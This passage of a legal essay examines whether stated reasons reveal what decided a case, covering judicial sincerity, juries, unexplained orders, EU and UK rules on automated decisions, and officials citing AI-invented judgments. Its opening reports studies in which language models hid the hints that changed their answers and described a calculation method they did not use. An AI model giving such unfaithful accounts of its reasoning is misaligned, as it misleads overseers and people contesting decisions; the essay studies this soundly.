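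The model's silence about the professor is much like the judges' silence about the defendant. In both experiments, something that readers would not accept as a good reason changed the answer, and the text gave a more acceptable reason for it. The measurements are not quite comparable, though. The Anthropic researchers could ask the same model the same question with and without the hint, so they knew which individual answers the hint had changed. Judges can't be tested this way because their first reading of an appeal could affect their second.

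A second test, which needs no hint, is to ask models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. If a model answers yes to both, or no to both, at least one answer is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, found that models sometimes did this systematically, with a plausible argument each time. The rates were 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

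That last model rarely contradicted itself in this experiment, yet it left out most of the hints in the Anthropic one, so consistent reasoning is not evidence of complete reasoning. As with letters from a benefits office, a reader can find the problem only by comparing two answers.

A model can also justify an answer correctly while misdescribing how it got there. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. That was false as an account of what the model had done, but it fully justified the answer, because anyone can follow those steps and confirm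 that the sum is 95.

Arithmetic is an easier case, because the school method proves the answer whatever happened inside the network, while nothing proves that recovery would be unfair. When the factors point both ways, a skilled writer can often produce a respectable letter for either result, as in the two letters about the telephone call and the leaflet. Reasons that could support the opposite decision with a few changes of emphasis give the reader much less assurance than a correct sum does.

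Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, oppose using language models in judges' chambers, partly on the grounds that a persuasive opinion is not evidence that the method behind it is reliable. They are responding to lawyers and judges who have asked models to interpret contracts and statutes, and to a few who would let models decide whole cases and write the opinions. The same caution applies to human opinions, as the war crimes experiment shows, but colleagues and higher courts at least come to know a human judge's habits.

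### Must deciders believe their reasons?

If reasons often fail to report what decided a case, one response is to demand more honesty. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) argues that judges have a duty to believe the reasons they give in their opinions. It defines a statement as sincere if and only if the speaker intends to say it and believes it. A judge who accidentally mixes up two names has said something false without being insincere.

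He distinguishes sincerity from candour, which also requires some disclosure. Suppose an appeal judge thinks two grounds, R1 and R2, would each be enough to decide a case, and has to write the opinion for a court whose members disagree about the reasons. If the judge publishes only R1, the opinion is sincere, because the judge believes R1 is sufficient. It is candid only if it discloses enough, and people disagree about how much is enough.

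Schwartzman argues that judges should believe the reasons they publish. A court can use force to take away a person's money or liberty, so it owes that person a justification they could in principle understand and accept. The justification has to be public so that people can assess it. If the judges do not believe what they publish, the public cannot examine the real grounds for the decision. Schwartzman adds that making grounds public improves them and treats people as capable of responding to reasons. He allows exceptions in extraordinary cases but thinks they are very rare.

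Many lawyers disagree, and Schwartzman lists their objections. Some think full honesty would damage the courts' legitimacy or make people less willing to obey controversial judgments. To get a majority, a judge on a panel may have to sign an opinion they only half believe. Frank disagreement can produce many separate opinions that leave the law less clear. When a court has to choose between two values that people hold sacred, some scholars think it does less harm by not saying so.

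Incompletely theorised agreements partly answer the objection about panels, which is the most practical one. Tribunal members who each believe the modest reason they sign, and keep their theories to themselves, are sincere but not very candid. A member who thinks the stated reason is irrelevant and signs only to get the claimant her money is not sincere.

The objection about legitimacy relies on the public trusting courts because of reasons that the judges do not hold. Such trust can last only while people do not know this. David Shapiro, an American law professor, also appealed to consequences when he defended candour in 1987. He thought that openness restrains judges' power and increases trust. Schwartzman accepts that such arguments matter but finds them too speculative to justify the duty on their own, because we do not ordinarily think lying is wrong only when it turns out badly.

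Sincere reasons may still not report what decided the case. A judge in the war crimes experiment may have felt some sympathy on reading the file, found the defence brief convincing because of it, and then honestly written that the brief was right. Schwartzman's definition of sincerity concerns whether people believe what they say, not why they believe it, so all 32 judges could have met it.

A stronger duty would require judges to search for the real causes of their decisions and disclose them. Richard Fallon, in *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017), distinguishes a minimum obligation, whose breach deserves blame, from an ideal of openness that goes further. This distinction seems right. We can reasonably blame an official for citing a leaflet they think irrelevant, but it is hard to blame them for failing to notice that the claimant reminded them of a difficult neighbour.

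The legal scholar Scott Altman argued in 1990 that judges should avoid too much introspection, because the mistaken belief that rules determine their decisions may restrain them. If they learned how much freedom they have, they might use it. Liu's results give this some support, since formal legal language and even an irrelevant legal definition made his judges more cautious. But the federal judges in the car accident experiment departed from a clear rule almost a quarter of the time, so their beliefs about rules did not restrain all of them.

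The alternative is to ask only whether the reasons stand up to scrutiny, not what the decider believed. This has some merit. If the leaflet does make it fair to recover part of the debt, it does so whatever the official privately thought. Courts cannot read minds, and letting every loser search for hidden motives would make trials long and unpleasant. US judges normally confine themselves to the agency's record for much the same reason.

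It also makes sense of reasons that come from a language model. Schwartzman's definition requires a speaker who intends to say something and believes it. Whether a model has intentions or beliefs is disputed. If it has none, its reasons are neither sincere nor insincere, like the slip of the tongue in his example, though they may still be good or bad.

Scrutiny works well when the stated reason is false, irrelevant or incomplete. K, for example, won in the High Court without having to prove what any official was thinking. Scrutiny works badly where the law allows either result, because if a refusal and a waiver could both be justified, something other than the quality of the reasons decided between them. In a close case, that other factor may be what the claimant has a right to complain about.

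The official's sincerity has practical consequences for claimants. If the official believes that the leaflet makes recovery fair, the claimant can put the refusal in doubt by showing that the leaflet came too late. If the official never believed it, the claimant will win that argument but still have to pay. The stated reason won't help the next claimant either, because an official has no inclination to apply a reason they never believed to other people's cases.

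A sincere official may still dislike an applicant and find her answers slightly less convincing than they are. Reading a single decision letter won't reveal this, even if the official is under a strict duty to be honest. Spamann and Klöhn found the effect of the defendant's character by comparing the decisions of judges who had nearly identical files, and they would have found the same effect if the judges had written no reasons.

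## Can a decision be contested when no reasons are given?

Researchers can compare many judges' decisions on the same appeal, but a claimant has only one decision to examine, and it may come without reasons. Some respected institutions decide very serious matters without giving reasons, as when juries convict people of murder by returning only a verdict or examiners fail candidates by giving only a mark.

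### Jury verdicts

Richard Taxquet went on trial in Liège, Belgium, in 2003 with seven others, for murdering a politician and trying to murder the politician's partner. After more than two months, the judge put 32 questions to the jury. Four were about Taxquet: whether he was guilty of each crime, and whether each was premeditated. The jury answered yes to all four, and the court sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

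In *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that a jury need not give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Something else in the procedure therefore has to make it understandable, such as precise questions to the jury, the trial judge's directions on the law and the evidence, or any right of appeal.

Taxquet's trial failed this test. The jury was asked the same questions about every defendant. It could answer yes if he had carried out the crime, given indispensable help or incited somebody else to commit it, so he never learned which of these the jury believed. An anonymous informer had told investigators that he was among those pressing for the killing, and nobody could tell whether the conviction rested on that information. He could appeal only on points of law. By contrast, the same court had earlier accepted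 a French verdict against Maurice Papon, an official in the wartime Vichy government, partly because the jury in his case had answered 768 questions.

Precise questions help because they break a verdict into findings. Suppose a jury decided the invented overpayment case. If it answered only whether recovery would be unfair, the claimant would not know the reason for a "no". But the jury could also answer whether staff had confirmed the amount by telephone, and from what date she could have noticed the mistake. If it gave a date before the office sent the leaflet, she could point to the error. The jury would still answer the question about fairness with only a yes or no.

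A judge's directions to the jury can also help the defence contest a verdict. The UK government told the court that a British judge reminds jurors of the evidence, explains the law and sets out the steps they should follow to reach a verdict. The defence hears all of this and can appeal if the judge gets the law wrong. But if the jury ignores correct directions, there is no record that it did so.

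A later Belgian case had the opposite outcome. A jury had answered yes to questions about guilt and premeditation, and the defendant received a life sentence. A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights thought she could understand her conviction from the questions, the sentencing judgment and the appeal ruling read together. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016) confirmed that her trial was fair, although seven judges dissented. The judgment and the ruling both came after the verdict, so they were better suited to justifying it than to explaining how the jury reached it. In Taxquet's case, Judge Jebens had raised a similar doubt about reforms in Belgium and Norway that had judges help write the reasons for jury verdicts. Jebens questioned whether those reasons reflect what the jurors thought, since the judges take no part in the jury's deliberations.

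### Marks and expert ratings

In the early 1990s, the European Parliament held a competition to recruit Italian-language administrators. One test gave candidates 45 minutes to cut a document of two or three pages to a tenth of its length. Angelo Innamorati scored 8.33 out of 20, below the pass mark of 10. He asked for the reasons and the marking criteria, but the Parliament gave him neither.

In *European Parliament v Angelo Innamorati* (1996), the European Court of Justice reversed a lower EU court's ruling that had annulled a selection board's decision for lack of reasons. It held that the candidate's mark was itself an adequate statement of reasons. The law keeps selection boards' proceedings secret to protect them from pressure, and the Court extended that secrecy to the marking criteria. Five years earlier, in the microscope case, it had insisted on reasons because the Commission had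 so much discretion.

The candidate could check that his mark of 8.33 was below the pass mark of 10, but not whether his summary deserved 8.33. He had to trust the procedure for that. The board had set its criteria in advance and hidden the candidates' names, at least three members had marked each summary, and the board had checked his again when he complained. Anonymous marking made it hard for an examiner with a grudge to fail him, but it did not help him find mistakes in the marking.

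A little more disclosure could reveal a lot about the mark. Three marks adding up to 25 would give an average of 8.33. The markers might have given him 8, 8 and 9, or they might have given him 5, 8 and 12, in which case one of them thought he should pass. The judges ruled out disclosing the attitudes of individual board members.

Innamorati also complained that the board had kept other candidates in the competition although their summaries were too long. The judges rejected this complaint because he had no evidence. He could hardly have obtained any without access to the other summaries. A benefits claimant who has seen only her own letter has the same difficulty.

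In *R v Higher Education Funding Council, ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993), the English High Court accepted a research rating given without reasons. The institute was a London college for postgraduate teaching and research in dentistry. A national funding council had rated its research at level 2, which affected how much public money it would receive. The council published the names of its expert assessors but did not explain the rating.

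The institute lost. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases*, the court held that some decisions require reasons by their nature, while others require them only if something about the particular decision triggers the duty. The rating was of the second kind, and nothing about it triggered the duty. Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017) explains that a decision can trigger the duty by appearing "aberrant". This test is hard for the loser to meet, because a judge who knows little about dental research can hardly tell whether a 2 is a strange rating for the institute.

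*Judgement day for dentistry experts* (Evans, 1995) quotes the court as saying that it would take "a great deal more than this" to persuade it that distinguished academics cannot give reasons for their own judgment. The court also criticised the council for having no agreed criteria. If assessors score each candidate against agreed criteria, they already have reasons to give when somebody asks for them.

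If a decision is issued without adequate reasons, someone may have to produce them later. In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), a High Court case, an art student had appealed against her grades. A college committee rejected her appeal in a letter that did not address her main arguments. After she sued, the head of the college, who had not sat on the committee, sent her a much fuller explanation. The judge warned against assuming that, once a committee has stated its reasons, further reasons from its chairman are those of the whole committee.

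### Unexplained orders from the US Supreme Court

A mark given without reasons mainly affects the candidate, but an unexplained order from a country's highest court also affects the judges who have to follow it. The US Supreme Court usually hears argument and publishes an opinion. A party can also ask it for emergency relief while a case is still under way, for example to suspend a lower court's order. Critics call the rulings on these requests the "shadow docket".

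Davis (2026), in *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, counts 49 substantive emergency rulings between October 2024 and October 2025, excluding death penalty cases and repeat applications. Fewer than a third of the applications resulted in a written opinion. ProPublica, using a different method, counted 63 emergency orders and 56 signed decisions in argued cases that term, the first time in more than two decades of records that emergency orders outnumbered signed decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* reviews 55 orders from a later period, January 2025 to January 2026.

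The Trump administration made about half of the applications in Davis's count and won 19 of the 21 that had a clear outcome. In *Supreme Court majority must show its work in rulings*, Harvard law professor Feldman reports that by July 2025 the Court had ruled for the administration 15 times, seven of them without explanation. In one of those seven, it lifted orders that had stopped the administration from dismantling the Department of Education, though the lower courts had explained those orders at length. Feldman points out that other judges could not tell whether the lower courts had misread the law, whether the wrong people had sued, or whether the president had inherent power over the department. He sees no similar problem when the Court leaves a ruling in place, since the lower court's reasons then stand.

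The Court nevertheless expects other judges to take guidance from its emergency orders. In *Trump v. Boyle* (July 2025), it said that these orders do not settle the merits but should inform how judges use their discretion in similar cases. A month later, in *NIH v. APHA*, Justice Gorsuch rebuked lower courts for failing to follow such orders.

*Boyle* concerned the president's dismissal of members of a consumer safety agency, and the Court relied on an earlier order about dismissals at two other agencies. That order had included a short explanation, so *Boyle* was fairly easy to follow. When the earlier order contains no explanation, a judge knows only the facts and the result. Even on the result model of precedent, the judge has to guess which facts made the winning side's case strong. One lower-court judge, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), complained of "sweeping rulings" with "minimal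 explanation".

The Court's defenders worry that giving reasons will commit it too early. NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge* reports that Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett have warned that explaining their preliminary views may "create a lock-in effect" as a case continues. Schauer's argument supports this concern. But if lower courts must follow an unexplained order, it also locks in a result, and it gives no reason that anyone can test. The justices could instead give a reason and label it provisional.

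Kannon Shanmugam, a lawyer who often argues before the Court, says that the justices need time to agree on their reasoning. Davis puts the median wait for a ruling at 22 days, and some justices had time to write dissents, which averaged more than 2,700 words. A majority has a harder task because at least five justices must agree on the text. They could still usually write one sentence naming the ground, such as that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court, even if they disagreed about the theory behind it.

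A full explanation at the end of the case may come too late. In June 2025, the Court lifted an order protecting eight men whom the government wanted to deport to South Sudan. The majority gave no reasons, and the government deported the men.

### The case for silence

Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English chief justice, told a new colonial governor never to give reasons. New Law Journal quotes him as saying "your judgment will probably be right, but your reasons will certainly be wrong".

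His advice is most plausible for decisions about whether a witness is telling the truth. A judge may disbelieve someone because of many small signs that are hard to put into words. A discrepancy between two dates is much easier to describe, so a judge who must give reasons may give it too much weight. Liu's experiment supports the premise that writing reasons can change a verdict. But some impressions are hard to write down because they are disreputable, such as a dislike of the witness's accent. A judge can also state a finding without reconstructing every impression behind it. A claimant who reads "We do not accept that you telephoned us" knows to look for her phone records.

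Reasons also take time to write, and busy courts give fewer of them. *Downright Indifference* (McAlister, 2020) examines the decisions that set no precedent, which make up nearly 90 per cent of the work of US federal appeals courts. In one week of October 2016, one appeals court ruled in 69 appeals by people without lawyers. In about 70 per cent of them, it gave no reasoning of its own and either adopted the lower court's reasons or found "no error". It did so in only three of the 35 appeals in which the person had a lawyer.

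Appeals without lawyers may be weaker on average, which could explain part of that gap. But over twenty years, the use of such decisions did not rise and fall with the number of cases, so workload does not explain their use well. The burden of writing reasons is a better argument for keeping them short than for omitting them, and McAlister proposes a minimum standard for most of these decisions. In Mrs Porter's case, the House of Lords accepted an inspector's reasons that were little more than a list.

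Another worry about giving reasons is that a badly chosen reason can do harm in later cases. In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), which settled a presidential election, the Supreme Court tried to prevent this by limiting its reasoning to the circumstances before it. A court can therefore explain a decision to the parties without making the explanation a precedent. Withholding reasons does not prevent bad law if other judges then have to work out for themselves what the result implies.

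A court that gives no reasons may also leave room for public debate. In 2014, the US Supreme Court declined without explanation to review rulings that had struck down state bans on same-sex marriage, and the debate continued in politics and in other courts until the Supreme Court decided the question the next year. However, the lower courts' opinions remained in force, so the losing states knew why they had lost.

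Even when the law requires reasons, they may be boilerplate or serve the judge more than the claimant. For *Reason-Giving in Court Practice*, Cohen (2012) observed ten days of deportation hearings in a French administrative court and interviewed seven of its judges. Most saw reasons both as a way to respect petitioners and as protection against reversal by a higher court, though two claimed only one of these motives. Cohen concludes that requiring reasons can rarely guarantee any particular benefit.

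One of those judges told a young man that his plan to marry, "if it exists", was too recent to prevent his deportation. This reason was cold and brief, but he could answer it with evidence of how long the relationship had lasted. The quality of the reasons was a less serious obstacle than the fact that an appeal would not have delayed his deportation. A judge who writes mainly to avoid reversal still has to address the points on which an appeal might succeed, which are often what the petitioner needs to know. Boilerplate is less useful, but courts can reject it, as the European judges did with the paragraph the Commission had copied.

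### What can take the place of reasons?

Precise questions come closest to reasons, because each answer is a finding that someone can check against the evidence. Published criteria can also expose a fault in a single decision if they concern facts the person knows. The judges in Innamorati's case allowed boards to disclose the criteria for the first stage of a competition, in which the board compares candidates' diplomas with the published requirements. A rejected candidate who holds the right diploma can show at once that the board made a mistake. It is much harder for a candidate to show a mistake under a criterion such as "quality of analysis", even if the examiners disclose a separate mark for it.

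Using several deciders reduces errors if they judge independently. If each of three markers has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly failing a script, a majority will wrongly fail it only about 10 per cent of the time. But a candidate who is wrongly failed cannot prove it, and extra markers do not help if they share the same prejudice. Publishing their separate marks would at least show the candidate whether they disagreed.

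A fresh hearing can correct a mistake that nobody has identified. The claimant presents her whole case to a new official, who may judge it differently. This is probably the best protection for someone who has received no reasons, if the new official can decide the merits. But she still does not know which part of her case needs better evidence, and she will not find out if the second official also writes only "Refused".

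Statistics can reveal a problem that no single decision letter would show. Suppose an office assigns a large number of cases at random, and one official refuses 80 per cent of requests while another refuses 40 per cent. At least half of the people the first official refused would then have won before the second. That is strong evidence that the office treats similar people differently, but it does not establish which official is too strict or too lenient. A claimant the first official refused also cannot use the figures to prove that she would have won before the second. The figures may be a good reason to give everyone the first official refused a fresh hearing, but somebody would still have to examine each case individually.

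## What does the law require when AI makes or drafts the decision?

A benefits office could end the difference between strict and lenient officials by giving every request to the same AI system. The office's legal duties would then depend on how it uses the system. The system might refuse a claimant's request with no official involved, recommend a refusal for an official to sign, or only write the letter after an official has decided to refuse. The claimant could receive the same letter in all three cases, so she may not know which rights she has.

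### When the system decides alone

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person may be based solely on automated processing only if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If a law authorises the decision, as it normally would for a benefits office, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

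For years lawyers disagreed about whether those words entitle people to an explanation of the decision in their own case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that they do. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", but the score it gave her indicated very good credit.

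An Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough. The agency added nothing, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted this. CK sued again, and an expert appointed by a Vienna court said she should receive information including her data, the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

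The CJEU did not adopt the list. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that the agency could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the benefits office did this, it might write, "We would have waived the debt if your savings had been below £1,000."

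The claimant could learn a lot from that sentence, but not why savings of £1,000 make recovery fair. The GDPR gives a right to an explanation, whereas administrative law duties to give reasons mainly require a justification. An agency could truthfully explain that it marked somebody down for her postcode without justifying the decision. However, the CJEU connected the two by holding that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision.

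The words "actually applied" also cause trouble for an office that uses a language model and only asks the model to explain a refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition when it had added the numbers another way. An office that passed on such an account would be in much the same position as Dun & Bradstreet, whose claim of equal weighting did not match the result. The CJEU required the agency to explain how it had reached the result that counted against CK.

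Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the rest was a trade secret. The CJEU held that an organisation must give the alleged secrets to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The solution resembles the one in *Landesbank Baden-Württemberg*, where judges could examine other banks' data themselves. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU ruled it incompatible with the GDPR.

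These EU rights may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider revision of digital law. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that amendment, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position only in October (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the negotiations that will settle the final text were still to come.

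The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general restriction on solely automated decisions, except for those that use sensitive data such as health records, and relies on safeguards instead. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK version has required an organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means to give the person information about it, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). British judges may take *Dun & Bradstreet* into account when they decide how much information the organisation must give, but it does not bind them.

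France has gone further for public authorities. In 2018 its Constitutional Council upheld a law that let them make individual decisions by algorithm alone, because of the conditions attached to it. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm, and if she appeals, it may not rely on the algorithm alone again. It may not decide by algorithm alone if it would have to keep the algorithm's main principles secret. It must also be able to explain to her, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm in her case. The Council concluded that no authority may decide solely by an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

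On a narrow reading, this limit applies only to systems that keep learning while in use. An office could avoid it by using one fixed version of a language model and testing each update before adopting it. But the office would still have to explain in detail how the model handled the claimant's file, and nobody can yet do that reliably for a large language model. So the requirement to explain probably excludes more systems than the ban on self-revision does.

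### When an official signs

An office can avoid most of these duties by involving an official. Huq points out that Article 22C does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the AI system greatly influences it. In the EU, the CJEU has blocked the easiest way to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else draws strongly on the score. An office whose staff sign nearly everything the system recommends may therefore still be making automated decisions under EU law.

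Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an official makes using an AI system's output. If Annex III of the Act lists that type of system as high-risk, anyone the decision seriously harms can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so in an EU country it would cover the recovery of an overpayment.

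It is unclear whether this right is already in force. An amending regulation postponed the rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, identifies the postponed rules as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the article that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1, so an authority could argue that no system counts as high-risk until that article applies. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

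EU institutions have a treaty duty to give reasons whether or not they use AI. In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Finck examined whether this duty can serve its purpose when AI informs an institution's decisions. They found it a useful starting point that leaves several matters unclear, and thought that neither data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps. Article 86 of the final Act partly fills one gap by requiring an account of the system's role.

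In the microscope case from Munich, the judges faulted the Commission for always following experts who might not have known the relevant sciences. Judges could likewise ask whether an institution that always follows an AI system's recommendations knows how well the system does the task.

Huq argues that English law already requires officials to ask that question. The duty comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select their pupils, with comprehensive schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools and had to arrange the selection of pupils before the school year began. The Secretary of State thought this unreasonable because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and he ordered the council to return to the comprehensive plan. The House of Lords ruled against him in 1976. Lord Diplock asked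 whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The Secretary of State had never found out whether the council could select pupils adequately without the teachers' help.

Huq would apply this duty to the AI system as well as to the facts of the case. An official who relies on a recommendation should have a reasonable basis for thinking the system is suitable and reliable, and the more the official relies on it, the more the authority should find out about it. In the invented overpayment case, the office might discover that the supplier had tested the system only on claimants who had hidden income. Those tests would be a poor basis for relying on its recommendations about people the office itself had misinformed.

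The duty is not very demanding. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said the authority normally decides how much to investigate. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough when AI contributes heavily to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where important interests are at risk. Huq thinks it is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, it may be irrational not to know whether the system works. Huq also cites a 2019 Court of Appeal ruling that an authority with wide discretion especially needs the relevant information.

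Huq's argument works best for recommendations that someone can check. An office can measure how often a system overlooks a telephone call in the file or misreads a bank statement, but it cannot measure errors about fairness in the same way, because it has no set of correct answers to compare them with. It could compare the system's recommendations with those of experienced officials, but some of those officials may be too strict. An authority might therefore carry out every inquiry Huq has in mind and still rely on a system whose judgments about fairness it cannot assess.

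### Reading the file oneself

Australian judges have looked instead at what the decision-maker personally considered. *Tickner v Chapman* (1995) arose from a plan to build a bridge to Hindmarsh Island. Aboriginal women opposed it because the area was sacred to them, for reasons they would not disclose publicly. A statute required the minister to consider the representations people made, but he relied on a summary of important ones. The Federal Court held that relying on the summary was not enough.

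In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the American law professor Frank Pasquale quotes the judgments. Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained. But the minister had to understand and evaluate the facts and arguments himself, and could not simply rely on "an assessment of their worth made by others". Justice Kiefel thought that a minister who read only a summary would be considering somebody else's view of the representations.

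An official who reads an AI system's summary of the claimant's file and then signs its recommendation would fail this test. But the test applies only where the law requires the decider to consider the material, and it can be unrealistic. Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every page of a file of more than 700 pages, like the one in the later case *Carrascalao*, but thinks the minister must consider the arguments that could decide the matter. The judges in *Carrascalao* could tell that the minister had not done so because he had at most 43 minutes to decide two people's cases.

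Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google AI service to handle appeals about unemployment benefits, and expected to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. As Pasquale describes the plan, the system analyses the hearing transcript and the documents, recommends that the state approve, deny or modify the claim, and drafts the ruling. A human referee reviews the draft and signs it if they agree. If not, the referee revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy.

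Five minutes is too short to read the transcript of a contested hearing, so the referee would mostly check whether the draft is plausible. Referees would also have a reason to agree with the draft, because disagreeing means extra work and an investigation. Experts quoted in press reports warned that mistakes could be hard to undo, since a Nevada court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own. If the draft wrongly stated that a claimant had lied about why she left her job, and the referee signed it, a court might have to accept that finding.

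US law offers less help against such a practice than Australian law. Pasquale cites Yee-Fui Ng, who wrote *Combatting the Code*, a book on automated government decisions. Ng notes that British and Australian courts can overturn a decision if the official relied so heavily on technology that they did not exercise their own discretion, but that the US has no such doctrine. The US Supreme Court did hold in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that the official who decides must consider the evidence, although assistants may sift and analyse it first. But when the dispute returned in 1941, the Court added that judges should not question officials about how they reached their decisions. A person who suspects that a referee signed without reading can therefore seldom get the evidence to prove it.

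A US challenge to an agency's AI-drafted reasons would more likely concern their text. The rule in *Chenery* would not stop the agency from using the draft, as long as an official adopted it when making the decision. The court would then look for the defects listed in *State Farm*. A language model could easily have written the paragraph on airbags that was missing in that case, and paragraphs on many other alternatives. In the DACA case, the Court wanted evidence that someone had considered an alternative. When software can quickly write reasons for rejecting an alternative, their presence in the document is only weak evidence that anyone considered it.

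### Orders that cite judgments nobody gave

If an official decides first and uses AI only to write the reasons, none of the special rights clearly applies, because the decision was neither solely automated nor based on the system's output. The ordinary duties to give reasons still apply. In 2026, courts in India and South Africa had to apply such duties to officials who had apparently used AI to find legal support and cited judgments that do not exist.

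In Gujarat, in western India, the firm Faiz Enterprise challenged a state tax officer's order. Thyagarajan, in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*, reports that the officer admitted using AI to draft the order and apologised unconditionally. He was still on probation and blamed his inexperience. On 20 August the High Court required tax officials to follow new statewide instructions on AI and warned that it would treat any breach as contempt of court. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports that the court also quashed the tax order and the appeal proceedings that followed it.

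Two weeks later, the Supreme Court of India reviewed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees against a man accused of misdescribing a consignment of diamonds to reduce the duty. Justice Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, records that the judges checked the customs officer's citations themselves and found that some of the cases did not exist and others did not support the officer's claims. The government's lawyer did not dispute this. The Court set the penalty aside without considering whether the man deserved it, and sent the case to a different officer.

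A customs commissioner decided against a company, Quanta Logistics, in an order that cited two non-existent Supreme Court judgments. When the company asked for copies of the judgments, the customs department could not produce them. In *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments*, Joshi reports that the department then agreed to have the order quashed and to decide the case again, so the court ruled by consent.

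In the South African case, six dismissed Post Office workers wanted arbitration while the Post Office was in business rescue, a procedure that protects a struggling company from legal proceedings. A commissioner at the state's labour dispute body allowed the arbitration, citing a judgment that he said settled the matter. Broughton (2026), in *Labour Court slams CCMA commissioner for relying on AI hallucination*, reports that the citation belonged to a case about spousal visas. Acting Judge Snyman inferred that the commissioner had used AI to find support for his reasoning. The judge stopped the arbitration in October, leaving the full challenge for later. Unlike the Bombay order, this was not a consent order, but the fake citation did not decide the outcome here either. Snyman called the commissioner's ruling a "nullity" because the law on business rescue barred the proceedings, and it would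 have barred them even if the commissioner had cited a real case.

The Indian Supreme Court has adopted a much stricter rule than US courts, which do not send a decision back when an agency's mistake clearly made no difference. In an earlier 2026 judgment, quoted in Datta, the Indian court held that a decision resting on fake AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the precedents had no direct bearing on the outcome.

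There are good reasons for the strict rule. Federal judges in the war crimes experiment wrote about a precedent that had no measurable effect on their decisions, so trying to find out whether a fake precedent affected a decision would often be hopeless. The rule also gives officials a strong reason to check the cases they cite. But it can harm people who did nothing wrong. If an official waives a claimant's debt for good reasons but also cites an invented case, the claimant could lose the waiver and have to start again.

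The courts in Gujarat and Bombay and the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether an official may adopt AI-written reasons that cite only real cases. In Gujarat the officer had confessed, in Bombay the department gave in, and in the Supreme Court the government did not argue. Datta accepted that AI can assist in reaching decisions but never replace the person who decides. Snyman would let arbitrators use AI for research if they check that each judgment exists and then read it.

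Citations are also relatively easy to check, because a lawyer can look them up. A benefits letter usually cites no cases, and its errors are more likely to concern facts, such as what the leaflet contained. The claimant may no longer have the leaflet to check. Court orders can contain factual errors too. Pasquale notes that staff of two US federal judges used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law, attributed invented quotations to defendants and named people who had no part in the case.

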